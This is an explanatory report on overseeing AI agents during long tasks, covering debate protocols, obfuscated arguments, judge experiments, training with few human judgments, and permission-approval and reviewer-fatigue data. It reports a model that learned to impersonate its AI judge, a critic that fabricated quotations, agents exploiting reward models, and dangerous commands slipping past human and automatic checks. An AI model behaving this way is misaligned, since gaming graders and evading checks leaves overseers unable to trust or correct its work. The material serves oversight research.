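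They also prove the converse. A judge who inspects $\ell$ bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can only ever reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different places. If $\ell = a\log_2 n$, that is fewer than $n^a$ places, and an ordinary debate of polynomial length can do the same job. So $O(\log n)$ inspected bits suffice for exactly the problems that debate can efficiently decide. (Formally, the class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows a limited amount of advice for each input size.)

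Counting places also gives a lower bound on $\ell$. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so $\ell$ must be at least $\log_2 n$. For an input of a million bits, this minimum is about 20, while the construction above needs 43 if the judge's calculation takes $n^2$ gates. Letting the judge choose bits at random and accepting an error rate of up to a third lowers the bound by only three bits.

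### An honest debater with limited computing power

These proofs give both debaters unlimited computing power, so the honest side might have to search through every possible reply to win. An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), avoids this problem. If a task takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs at most on the order of $T\log T$ steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as the task gets longer.

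In the simplest version, a person checks at most one step. Alice writes out every step, including predictions of what a person would say wherever the task calls for human judgment. Bob then picks which step the person checks.

People often disagree, so in another version Alice predicts what share of them would give each answer. For example, suppose Alice is an AI system reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes the prediction, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

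The number of ratings grows as $K^2$, where $K$ measures how much small errors in individual judgments can change the final result. $K$ is small for an average over many judgments. If the result flips whenever any single judgment flips, $K$ can be as large as $T$, and debate saves nothing. Even when $K$ is constant, the number of ratings can be large. With $K = 1$, the published protocol needs about 20 million ratings because it has to estimate the share to within 1/600. A survey of 400 people would estimate the share to within five percentage points, but the proof doesn't cover an estimate that rough.

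People judge debates only during training. Afterward, the two systems still debate, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob finds a flaw. Debate therefore reduces the cost per judgment $c$. These results don't determine $N$, the number of debates training needs, in the cost formula.

### Inspected bits and human judgments

Of the 23 bits in the million-gate example, 20 only identify which gate to look at. The judge can check the other three without knowing anything else about the circuit. By contrast, an engineer who looks at step 61 has to know what the clinic asked for and how the rest of the software uses appointment times.

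Suppose, as before, that getting oriented takes an hour and checking each step takes 30 seconds. Reading the whole log then takes four hours and 20 minutes for 400 steps and about 34 hours for 4,000. With a debate, the judge checks only one step, which takes an hour and 30 seconds for either log, including orientation. But if the larger project takes ten hours to understand, judging the debate takes just over ten hours. In the 2024 result, the judge's time is proportional to $l\log T$, where $l$ is the length of the material needed for one judgment. If $l$ grows with the task, each judgment takes longer.

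The judge's mistakes also matter more in a debate, because a debater can look for them. If the engineer would wrongly see a mistake in 1% of good steps, a flawless 400-step log has a 98% chance of containing at least one such step. If Bob can predict which step it is, Bob wins even though the work is correct. Having three people judge the disputed step reduces the 98% to about 11% if their errors are independent. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists systematic errors, which most people share, as an open problem for debate.

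The results also require a complete record of the work in steps that a person can judge. But an AI system may rely on something it learned from millions of examples and can't easily justify step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person can judge may be far longer than the system's own reasoning. If the number of steps is squared, 400 steps become 160,000, and a million become a trillion, which is too many to write out.

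Writing out only the short version and expanding whichever step Bob disputes would take much less work. If the expanded step contains further steps that are too hard for a person, the debaters can expand one of those in turn. But this only works if Bob knows which step to dispute.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Let $x$ be the product of two very large secret prime numbers. A quick test shows that $x$ isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of $x$. At most two of these 1,000 claims are false. Bob knows that at least one is false, but finding it would mean factoring $x$, and widely used encryption depends on that being very hard.

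If Bob picks a range at random, he has at most a one in 500 chance of picking a false claim. Alice can then divide that range into 1,000 smaller ones, and so on. Bob will almost certainly end up disputing a true statement, and the human judge, who makes no mistake, will side with Alice.

This is called an *obfuscated argument*. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that such arguments came up when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every question they had been studying. The debater supports an answer with many claims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong, about five of every ten claims will be false, but perhaps neither side knows which ones.

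Long, correct arguments can look the same to the judge as obfuscated ones. In both cases, one debater says that a mistake is very unlikely, the other says that there must be one somewhere, and almost every step that anyone checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. A judge who rejected all other arguments would not be misled by obfuscated ones, but would also reject a lot of good work.

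Software can have the same problem even when nobody intends to deceive. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function contains bugs without being able to say where, and the programmer probably doesn't know either.

### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

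*Prover-estimator debate* removes the need for Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into $q$ smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses one of them and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. Alice earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and the reward grows with the size of the error.

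Suppose one of the $q$ claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a $1/q$ chance of being false. Alice will most likely choose a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only $1/q$. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, Bob's estimate is off by at most $1/q^2$, so Alice gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

For honest arguments to win, they must not depend too delicately on any of their parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *$\rho$-stable* if, at every split,

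$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

whenever each smaller claim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so $\rho = 4$. But if all $q$ claims have to be true, $\rho$ is $q$.

The number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal depends on stability, and is on the order of $\rho^d$ for $d$ rounds of splitting. Five rounds with 16 claims each cover about a million steps. Ignoring constants, this takes about 1,000 debates with $\rho = 4$ and about a million, or one for every step, with $\rho = 16$. The exponent $a$ in the cost formula is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. So even if each debate needs only one short human judgment, the total number of judgments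 can grow in proportion to the length of the task.

Bob also needs a lot of computing power. The bound on Bob's work contains a factor of $q\,2^{3q}$, which grows from 16,384 at four claims per round to about $4.5\times10^{15}$ at 16. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing one takes exponential time, so training would have to find a good strategy some other way.

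The original main theorem had an error in the definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrected. The protocol protects against false arguments even if they are unstable, but it also rejects a correct argument if the prover has no stable way to present it. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes praised the theory but wrote that it shouldn't much change people's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, partly because it doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano originally described.

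AISI expects most real work to have at least one unstable point. For example, if Alice misunderstands what the clinic wants, no amount of good evidence about the code makes up for it.

### Experiments with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technical topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one true and one false, and each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

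Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition called consultancy, where a single AI system argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. When the researchers combined the answers of several people and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate clearly helped, but guessing would have been right half the time. If judges are right 57.6% of the time and err independently, a majority vote needs more than 100 judges to be right 95% of the time. Confident answers were more accurate in a larger sample, where 74% of those given with at least 75% confidence were correct, compared with 61% of all answers.

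In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. People reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

### Experiments with AI judges

If a weaker AI system could judge the debates, people would have to judge only a sample of them. Carro and colleagues found that this works for some models and fails for others:

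| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but the other two changes were statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticized the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims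 rather than just summarizing them. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a human judge in a similar setting might need to read only one critique.

A critic can also learn to mislead the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to add remarks that impersonated the judge, and late in training it did so in almost every solution. Both the judge's verdicts and the model's answers became less accurate.

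Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, and with the critic it then stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was criticizing. Limits of up to 150 words kept the debate balanced, but Kenton and colleagues note that such limits can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. This could be a serious restriction on long tasks, where explaining a mistake may mean describing several steps that are far apart.

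None of these experiments varied the length of the task, so they can't show how human time grows with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models show logarithmic growth. Researchers could test this with a set of logs of 40, 400 and 4,000 steps, planting one mistake in half of them and timing how long people take to reach a verdict with and without a debate.

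Some earlier experiments more closely match the case of an engineer who hasn't read the log. According to Carro and colleagues' review, debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, judges did not consistently do better with debate than they did alone.

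## Can judgments on short tasks, or a few on long ones, train an agent for long work?

People use debate and decomposition to make each judgment quicker. A developer could instead accept slow judgments and try to train the model with very few. An engineer who has built fifty small websites can usually take on a large booking system after seeing one or two like it. Similarly, a model already trained on much of the internet may need only a few examples of long work. The theoretical bounds on $N$ don't rule this out, because they cover the worst case for a learner that starts with little more than a list of candidate models.

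### Effective horizon length

Cotra's influential forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), assumed that training would take much more computation as tasks got longer. It estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy. Her biggest uncertainty was the *effective horizon length*, which is how much data a model has to process before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse, according to the definition quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*. Cotra measured it in seconds of experience at human speed. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word and might be years for learning a new profession.

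Her formula, with $E$ for the effective horizon length, is

$$\text{training computation} = F \times E \times K P^{\alpha},$$

where $F$ is the computation per second of experience, $P$ the number of parameters in the model, and $KP^\alpha$ the number of examples it needs. She used $K = 1{,}700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$. For a model with 3 billion parameters that learns new video games as quickly as a person, she set $E$ to one hour. The formula then requires about 65 billion examples of an hour each, which would have cost about $200 million in computing in 2020.

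In this formula, the length of the task affects how long each example takes but not how many examples are needed. If people had to judge every example and needed time in proportion to its length, the exponents in the cost formula would be $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Cotra's median estimate for the whole training run was $10^{31}$ operations if the effective horizon was seconds to minutes, and $10^{38}$ if it was months to years.

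She also gave reasons why the effective horizon might be much shorter than the task. Suppose a simulated robot has to learn to control a complicated body and then walk left for 10,000 steps to earn a reward. Controlling the body is hard to learn, but feedback comes after every step. Choosing the direction takes 10,000 steps to test, but there is almost nothing to learn. If 99.9% of the examples concern movement and 0.1% concern direction, the average length is

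$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 10{,}000 \approx 11 \text{ steps}.$$

In a more general version, a fraction $q$ of the examples have the shortest length, the same fraction of the remainder are ten times as long, and so on, from one second up to 32 years. The average example lasts 4.4 years with $q = 0.2$ and 15 minutes with $q = 0.8$. With $q = 0.9$, the number of examples falls tenfold each time the length rises tenfold, so every length takes about the same total time, and the average example lasts nine seconds. If judging time is proportional to task length, $q = 0.9$ is also the point at which every length takes about the same total human oversight time.

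Two years later, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra thought it more likely that short training tasks would be enough. She had come to think that AI could speed up AI research before it could learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She also expected reinforcement learning after pre-training to need far less data than pre-training. But she had seen little evidence that developers could cheaply train a model to master complex new skills.

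Cotra's original forecast put human-level AI around the 2050s, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error to her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Keeping only the version with an effective horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed the forecast, so its failure is weak evidence about whether long tasks need long training examples.

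The growth of METR's time horizons is better evidence. Cotra had predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026. By November, models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's report on METR's newer tests. No company could have paid people to judge billions of day-long tasks, so models must have learned to do tasks this long mainly through pre-training, shorter tasks and automatic verdicts.

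Automatic verdicts may play a large role. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on easily verified software tasks than on METR's suite, whereas the author had expected a factor of four. The gap could exist because developers can train on such tasks without paying for judgments, or because an agent can test its own work as it goes. Either way, progress on these tasks may be weak evidence of progress on long work that only a person can judge.

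### A few careful judgments or many quick ones

Suppose a developer has $2 million for judgments of very long work, and an experienced engineer costs $200 an hour. The money pays for 100,000 judgments of six minutes each or 1,000 judgments of ten hours each. In ten hours, the engineer could try out the booking system thoroughly and read the important parts of its code. If 1,000 judgments are enough to train the agent, each review can be much longer. A hundred engineers who spend five working days on each judgment would finish 1,000 of them in 50 working days, for $8 million. But if the agent keeps training during that time, many of the judgments will be about behavior it no longer shows.

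The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in 2024 that oversight is mostly a problem of limited human time. People could eventually work out whether most of an agent's actions are good, but they can't spend that long on each one. On this view, an oversight method is useful if it gives more accuracy per hour of human time, even if people could have reached the same verdict without it.

Whether careful judgments are worth the extra time depends on the errors in the quick ones. If errors are random, a yes-or-no label that is right with probability $p$ is worth about $(2p-1)^2$ perfect labels, the same adjustment that Guo applied to wrong step labels. In 10,000 hours, a developer can collect 20,000 half-hour judgments or 1,000 ten-hour judgments. If the quick ones are right 70% of the time and the careful ones 95%, the quick ones are worth 3,200 perfect labels and the careful ones 810.

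This calculation favours quick judgments by a factor of four, but it fails if their errors are systematic. If half an hour is too short to check who has access to patient records, 20,000 quick judgments will train the agent to ignore problems with that access.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested the trade-off on short yes-or-no questions about language and common sense. A good label cost an imaginary $1. A cheap one cost $0.10 and came from a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the cheap labels first and then on the good ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget:

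| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A small budget would have bought too few good labels to train on. With a larger budget, the model had already learned what it could from cheap labels, and good ones improved it further. We would expect this if the small model kept making the same mistakes.

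Larger models needed fewer labels. On multiple-choice exam questions, between 256 and 1,024 good labels were enough to bring out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, but not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's own training of GPT-4o-mini may have made these questions especially easy for it.

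If the trend holds for long work, developers will be able to afford more careful judgments as models improve. But the labels in this experiment mostly brought out knowledge the models already had, and a model may have learned what a good calendar looks like without learning how to manage a 400-step project. The questions were also short, and the cheap labels came from a model, so the results don't show how a hurried engineer's verdicts would compare with a careful engineer's.

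Developers could combine quick and careful judgments by training a reward model on hundreds of thousands of quick ones, then using a thousand careful ones to teach it how the two verdicts usually differ.

### From short tasks to longer ones

An agent that could learn everything from short tasks would hardly need judgments on long ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *h1* with grade-school maths problems. They chained the problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. For example, a babysitter's earnings determined the price of a wallet, and the amount still needed to buy it determined the length of a letter. The 3-billion-parameter model received a reward only if the last answer was right.

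Before this training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If chaining added no difficulty of its own, it would have solved $0.828^h$ of the chains with $h$ problems. It did much worse:

| Problems in the chain | Expected from single problems | Before training | After training in stages, at least up to this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
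| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems raised the success rate on pairs to only 39.4% and didn't help with longer chains. The model apparently had to learn to keep track of earlier results, which single problems don't require. Training only on chains of five didn't help either, because the model almost never succeeded and so got almost no reward.

Training in stages, from single problems up to chains of five, worked because each stage prepared the model for the next. After training on chains of up to four, the model solved 9.2% of chains of five, almost as many as it solved after also training on chains of five. It also did better on harder, unchained competition problems. Motwani and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training in stages needs exponentially fewer attempts than training at full length from the start.

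The longer chains needed no new human labels, because a program could calculate the final answer from the original problems. Engineers could similarly chain small software tasks with automatic tests, as long as the tests also cover how the parts work together.

Sung, Zhang and Hooi (2026), in *KLong*, trained an agent in stages for much longer work. The agent first learned from pieces of a stronger model's long trajectories, then practised with longer and longer time limits. It beat Kimi K2 Thinking, a model about ten times its size, by 11.28% on PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers. It also improved on shorter software tasks.

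Other experiments found narrower transfer. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy planning problems helped with harder ones under every method except plain fine-tuning on examples. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that the benefit of training on easy problems shrinks as the test problems get harder. On one set of questions, training at one difficulty level gave almost no benefit at others.

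Harder problems may be better for training. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on the two hardest of five difficulty levels had the best average results across all five. But these experiments are about difficulty more than length, and a long task can consist of easy steps.

If training transfers mainly between tasks of similar length, a developer has to train the agent on gradually longer tasks and judge some work at every stage. Suppose the stages are tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and each judgment takes 27% as long as the task, the ratio from GDPval. With 1,000 judgments at every stage, judging takes about 17,000 hours, half of them on the 32-hour tasks. If each stage needs only half as many judgments as the one before, the total falls to about 1,600 hours and grows only with the logarithm of the length of the longest task. But the agent would then have to learn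 what is different about 32-hour tasks from 31 judgments.

There is some reason to expect that such training could work. *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that people complete very long projects by combining many shorter skills with a few general ones, such as planning and learning from setbacks. An agent that has learned the general skills may need little further training as tasks get longer. In the chained maths problems, the model had to learn something beyond the single steps, which supports the claim that long tasks draw on more than short skills. But a chain of five grade-school problems is too short to show whether the need for further training falls as tasks get longer.

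### Learning from long examples

An agent can also learn from complete examples of good work. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, studied how much of each example to use. Their agent, a model with 8 billion parameters, learned to work in a command-line terminal by imitating trajectories from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers cut off these trajectories at four different lengths, then gave each trained agent eight attempts at every test task:

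| Tokens kept | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 24 | 78 | 10 hours |
| About 8,000 | 25 | 97 | 22 hours |
| About 12,000 | 29 | 111 | 35 hours |
| About 16,000 | 26 | 110 | 51 hours |

Agents trained only on the beginnings of trajectories tended to stop too early. Those trained on longer examples learned to recover from errors, but those trained on the longest often kept working when they no longer needed to. Dang and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the variety of situations late in a trajectory. Many tasks start with similar steps, but by the end each agent has a different history, so the same number of examples teaches less about any one situation.

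Choosing among the long examples worked better than using all of them. The researchers first trained the agent on the beginnings of the examples, then on the continuations to which it already gave the highest probability. Successful attempts rose from 110 to 126, or to 122 with only half of the long data. None of this supervision came from people, and even the longest examples were far shorter than the million tokens an agent may produce on a 90-minute task. So the levelling off at 12,000 tokens applies to this small model and its teacher, and isn't a general limit on how much long work an agent can learn from.

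In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) got good results from much longer examples. They trained a model on just 78 trajectories of software and research work, averaging 42,400 tokens each. The model scored 73.5% on a test of agents' abilities, about one and a half times the score of a model trained on 10,000 other examples. Sixty of the 78 requests came from the actual work of developers and researchers, and people worked with an AI system to complete them.

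This is the strongest sign that a few long examples can be enough. But they were demonstrations, which usually take longer to produce than judgments. If each took a person ten hours, all 78 would take 780 hours. That is feasible, but the time for each grows with the length of the task. Demonstrations also show the agent only good work, while judgments of its own attempts can correct mistakes that the demonstrators never make.

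### Guidance during a run

A person can also help an agent while it works, so that fewer long attempts are wasted. Fu, Wu and colleagues (*Interaction As Intelligence Part2*, 2025) tried this on AI research tasks with runs of 10 to 30 hours. People checked on the agent, Claude Sonnet 4, from time to time, and when it went off course they pointed out a mistake, suggested a strategy or supplied missing knowledge. The agent received their messages at its next step, so neither side had to stop for the other.

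The researchers collected trajectories for 18 training tasks, filtered out bad actions with simple rules and a language model, and trained another model, GLM-4.5, on the rest. It then attempted 20 test tasks without help:

| Version of GLM-4.5 | Average score |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 11.85 |
| Trained on runs without human guidance | 12.66 |
| Trained on guided runs, bad actions included | 18.46 |
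| Trained on guided runs, bad actions removed | 21.86 |

Almost all of the improvement disappeared without human guidance. The trained model had also become more patient and kept improving its results for up to 16 hours, whereas the original stopped making progress after about four. In one case, the original model checked on a job after 30 or 60 seconds, treated it as failed, and stopped it while it was still loading.

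The exact scores are uncertain because there were so few test tasks. A single task accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the gain over the untrained model. The trained model still scored slightly below Claude Sonnet 4, whose work it had learned from.

Guidance takes much less human time than constant supervision if the person can look away for most of the run. Someone who checks on a 30-hour run for ten minutes every hour spends five hours on it. One such run on each of 18 tasks would take 90 hours of human time instead of 540. But if checks have to stay an hour apart, their number still grows in proportion to running time. Slower growth would require an agent that asks for help only when it needs it.

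### AI graders in place of people

AI systems will probably have to make most of the training judgments on long work, because a model may make millions of attempts. People can still contribute their judgment by writing a *rubric*, a list of requirements that an AI grader applies to every attempt. For PaperBench, people spent weeks writing the rubric for each paper, while Sung and colleagues had an automated system collect papers and write the rubrics for their training tasks. But if nobody checks the rubrics, an agent may learn to satisfy requirements that don't matter.

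An AI grader or reward model that agrees with people on short answers may not agree with them on long work. *LongRM* (2025) introduced a benchmark that measures how accurate reward models are at different input lengths. Its questions come from existing collections of long documents with known answers. The benchmark can show whether a reward model loses track of a long text, but not whether it would agree with an engineer about a week-long software project, which has no known answer.

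Measuring that agreement also takes human time. If a grader agrees with experts about 80% of the time, estimating the rate to within five percentage points takes about 250 expert judgments. That is 25 hours of work if each judgment takes six minutes, and 2,500 hours if each takes ten hours. The developer needs a separate sample for each range of task lengths, because an average over all lengths can hide poor agreement on the longest tasks. The samples also have to come from the current agent's work, since training changes which mistakes appear in it.

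Even a grader whose accuracy doesn't fall with length becomes less useful on long tasks if the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose it approves 95% of good attempts and 5% of bad ones:

| Agent's success rate | Share of approved attempts that are good |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 2% | 28% |

At a success rate of 2%, most of the rewards go to bad work, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

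Training also makes the grader's mistakes more common, as when the model in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to impersonate its judge. AISI's research agenda *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* distinguishes two sources of such errors. People may have approved flawed work in the training data, perhaps because it was too long to check, or the reward model may have generalized incorrectly from correct judgments. More careful judgments help with the first problem, but fixing the second requires judgments on the unusual work the agent produces once it starts to exploit the reward model.

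Developers usually fix each exploit they notice. AISI warns that this probably leaves exploits that are harder to catch, and lists as an open question whether the resulting models learn increasingly complex ones. Long tasks make this worse because an agent has more places to hide a shortcut and a reviewer has less time to check each one.

### When the true result comes too late

Even an expert with unlimited time can't judge some work until the results are in. For example, an agent might advise a laboratory on an experiment that takes a year. For such cases, AISI suggests *consistency training*, which teaches a model to give answers that are consistent with each other, without anyone telling it which ones are right.

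AISI describes a method by Wen and colleagues (2025) that searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others and no two contradict each other. For example, the labels can't mark as true both "this drug lowers blood pressure in all patients" and "some patients' blood pressure stays the same on this drug". On short problems, training on these labels worked nearly as well as training on human labels. In principle, the method takes no human time per example, however long the task is.

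The method is harder to apply to long projects. A short question has obvious variants whose answers must match, but a plan for a year-long experiment depends on many assumptions, and the model would have to work out which other questions are relevant. AISI notes that nobody knows whether checking consistency on a limited set of questions is enough to make a model consistent overall.

A consistent set of answers can also be wrong. If the agent's plan for a clinic rests on the false assumption that patients prefer evening appointments, the opening hours, staffing and reminders can all fit together. To find the mistake, someone has to ask the patients or wait to see what they book.

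## What does it take to oversee an agent that works for days or weeks?

Once an agent is in use, its supervisor has to catch mistakes before they cause harm, usually long before there is a finished product to judge. Suppose an agent takes an action every ten seconds, day and night, for five days, for a total of 43,200 actions. Approving each one in five seconds would take 60 hours, and three people would have to share the job in shifts to cover the full day. If one person did it alone in eight-hour days, with the agent paused overnight and during every approval, the run would take 22.5 working days.

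Five seconds is also barely enough to read a command, let alone work out what it will do. In practice, people approve far fewer actions than this. Much of the evidence on what they do instead comes from Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code.

### How people supervise agents in practice

At the start of 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the stretch of work between a person's message and the point where the agent stops.)

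Experienced users therefore seem to approve less in advance and step in more when something goes wrong. Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring, but also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving everything. An interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes people missed.

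Anthropic found that customers who build their own agents on its models supervise them less on harder tasks. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and a manual check found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The researchers also couldn't link each agent's actions into a whole run, so the percentages don't distinguish a person who approved every step from one who checked occasionally.

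Anthropic studied only its own models, and almost half of the customers' actions were in software engineering, where people can test the results. The runs were also short, with a median turn of 45 seconds in Claude Code. Even at the peak in early January, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes.

Later data cover more ambitious work, but still not runs of several days. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each message from a person set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People who seemed to know the subject well got 12 actions and 3,200 words of output per message, while novices got five actions and 600 words. Even at 100 actions per message,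 the five-day run would need 432 messages. The analysis leaves out sessions in which nobody talks to the agent while it works. Anthropic describes these as a substantial share of use, and they presumably include most runs lasting several days.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the clearest evidence on how well people judge single actions. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent, and once in each session the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. At that rate, someone approving requests for 60 hours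 would let through 19 of every 20 dangerous commands.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they weren't working on their own projects. People whose own work was at risk might read more carefully.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automatic check, in which a model reviews each action and blocks risky ones. It stopped 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. People stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Using both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. Six is a small number, but human approval seems least effective on the commands that the automatic check misses.

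In August, Anthropic made this check the default for most individual users and small teams. The evidence for it is the company's study of its own product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people stop reading repeated requests, but points out that 11% of the harmful actions still got past the check, and asks for more independent confirmation. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the check missed 81% of risky actions in a set of deliberately ambiguous tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

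### When more requests make a reviewer less reliable

If attention runs out, a supervisor who asks to see more actions may catch fewer dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, calculates how this could happen. In this model, a reviewer who has already handled $\ell$ requests catches a dangerous action with probability

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\big),$$

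where $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With $C = 25$, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 requests, 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan then used 125 actions by programming agents, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A program scored each action for risk, sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer, and let the rest go ahead. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions skip review, but it also tires the reviewer.

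| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best shares are this high because Turan chose mostly difficult cases, which the program scored badly. In an ordinary run, where nearly all actions are harmless, a supervisor should presumably review a much smaller share.

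These results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than fitted to measurements of people. Anthropic's testers also became less reliable as requests accumulated, but they started at 17%, not 100%. The formula also leaves out rest, so it describes one long sitting better than a week of supervision.

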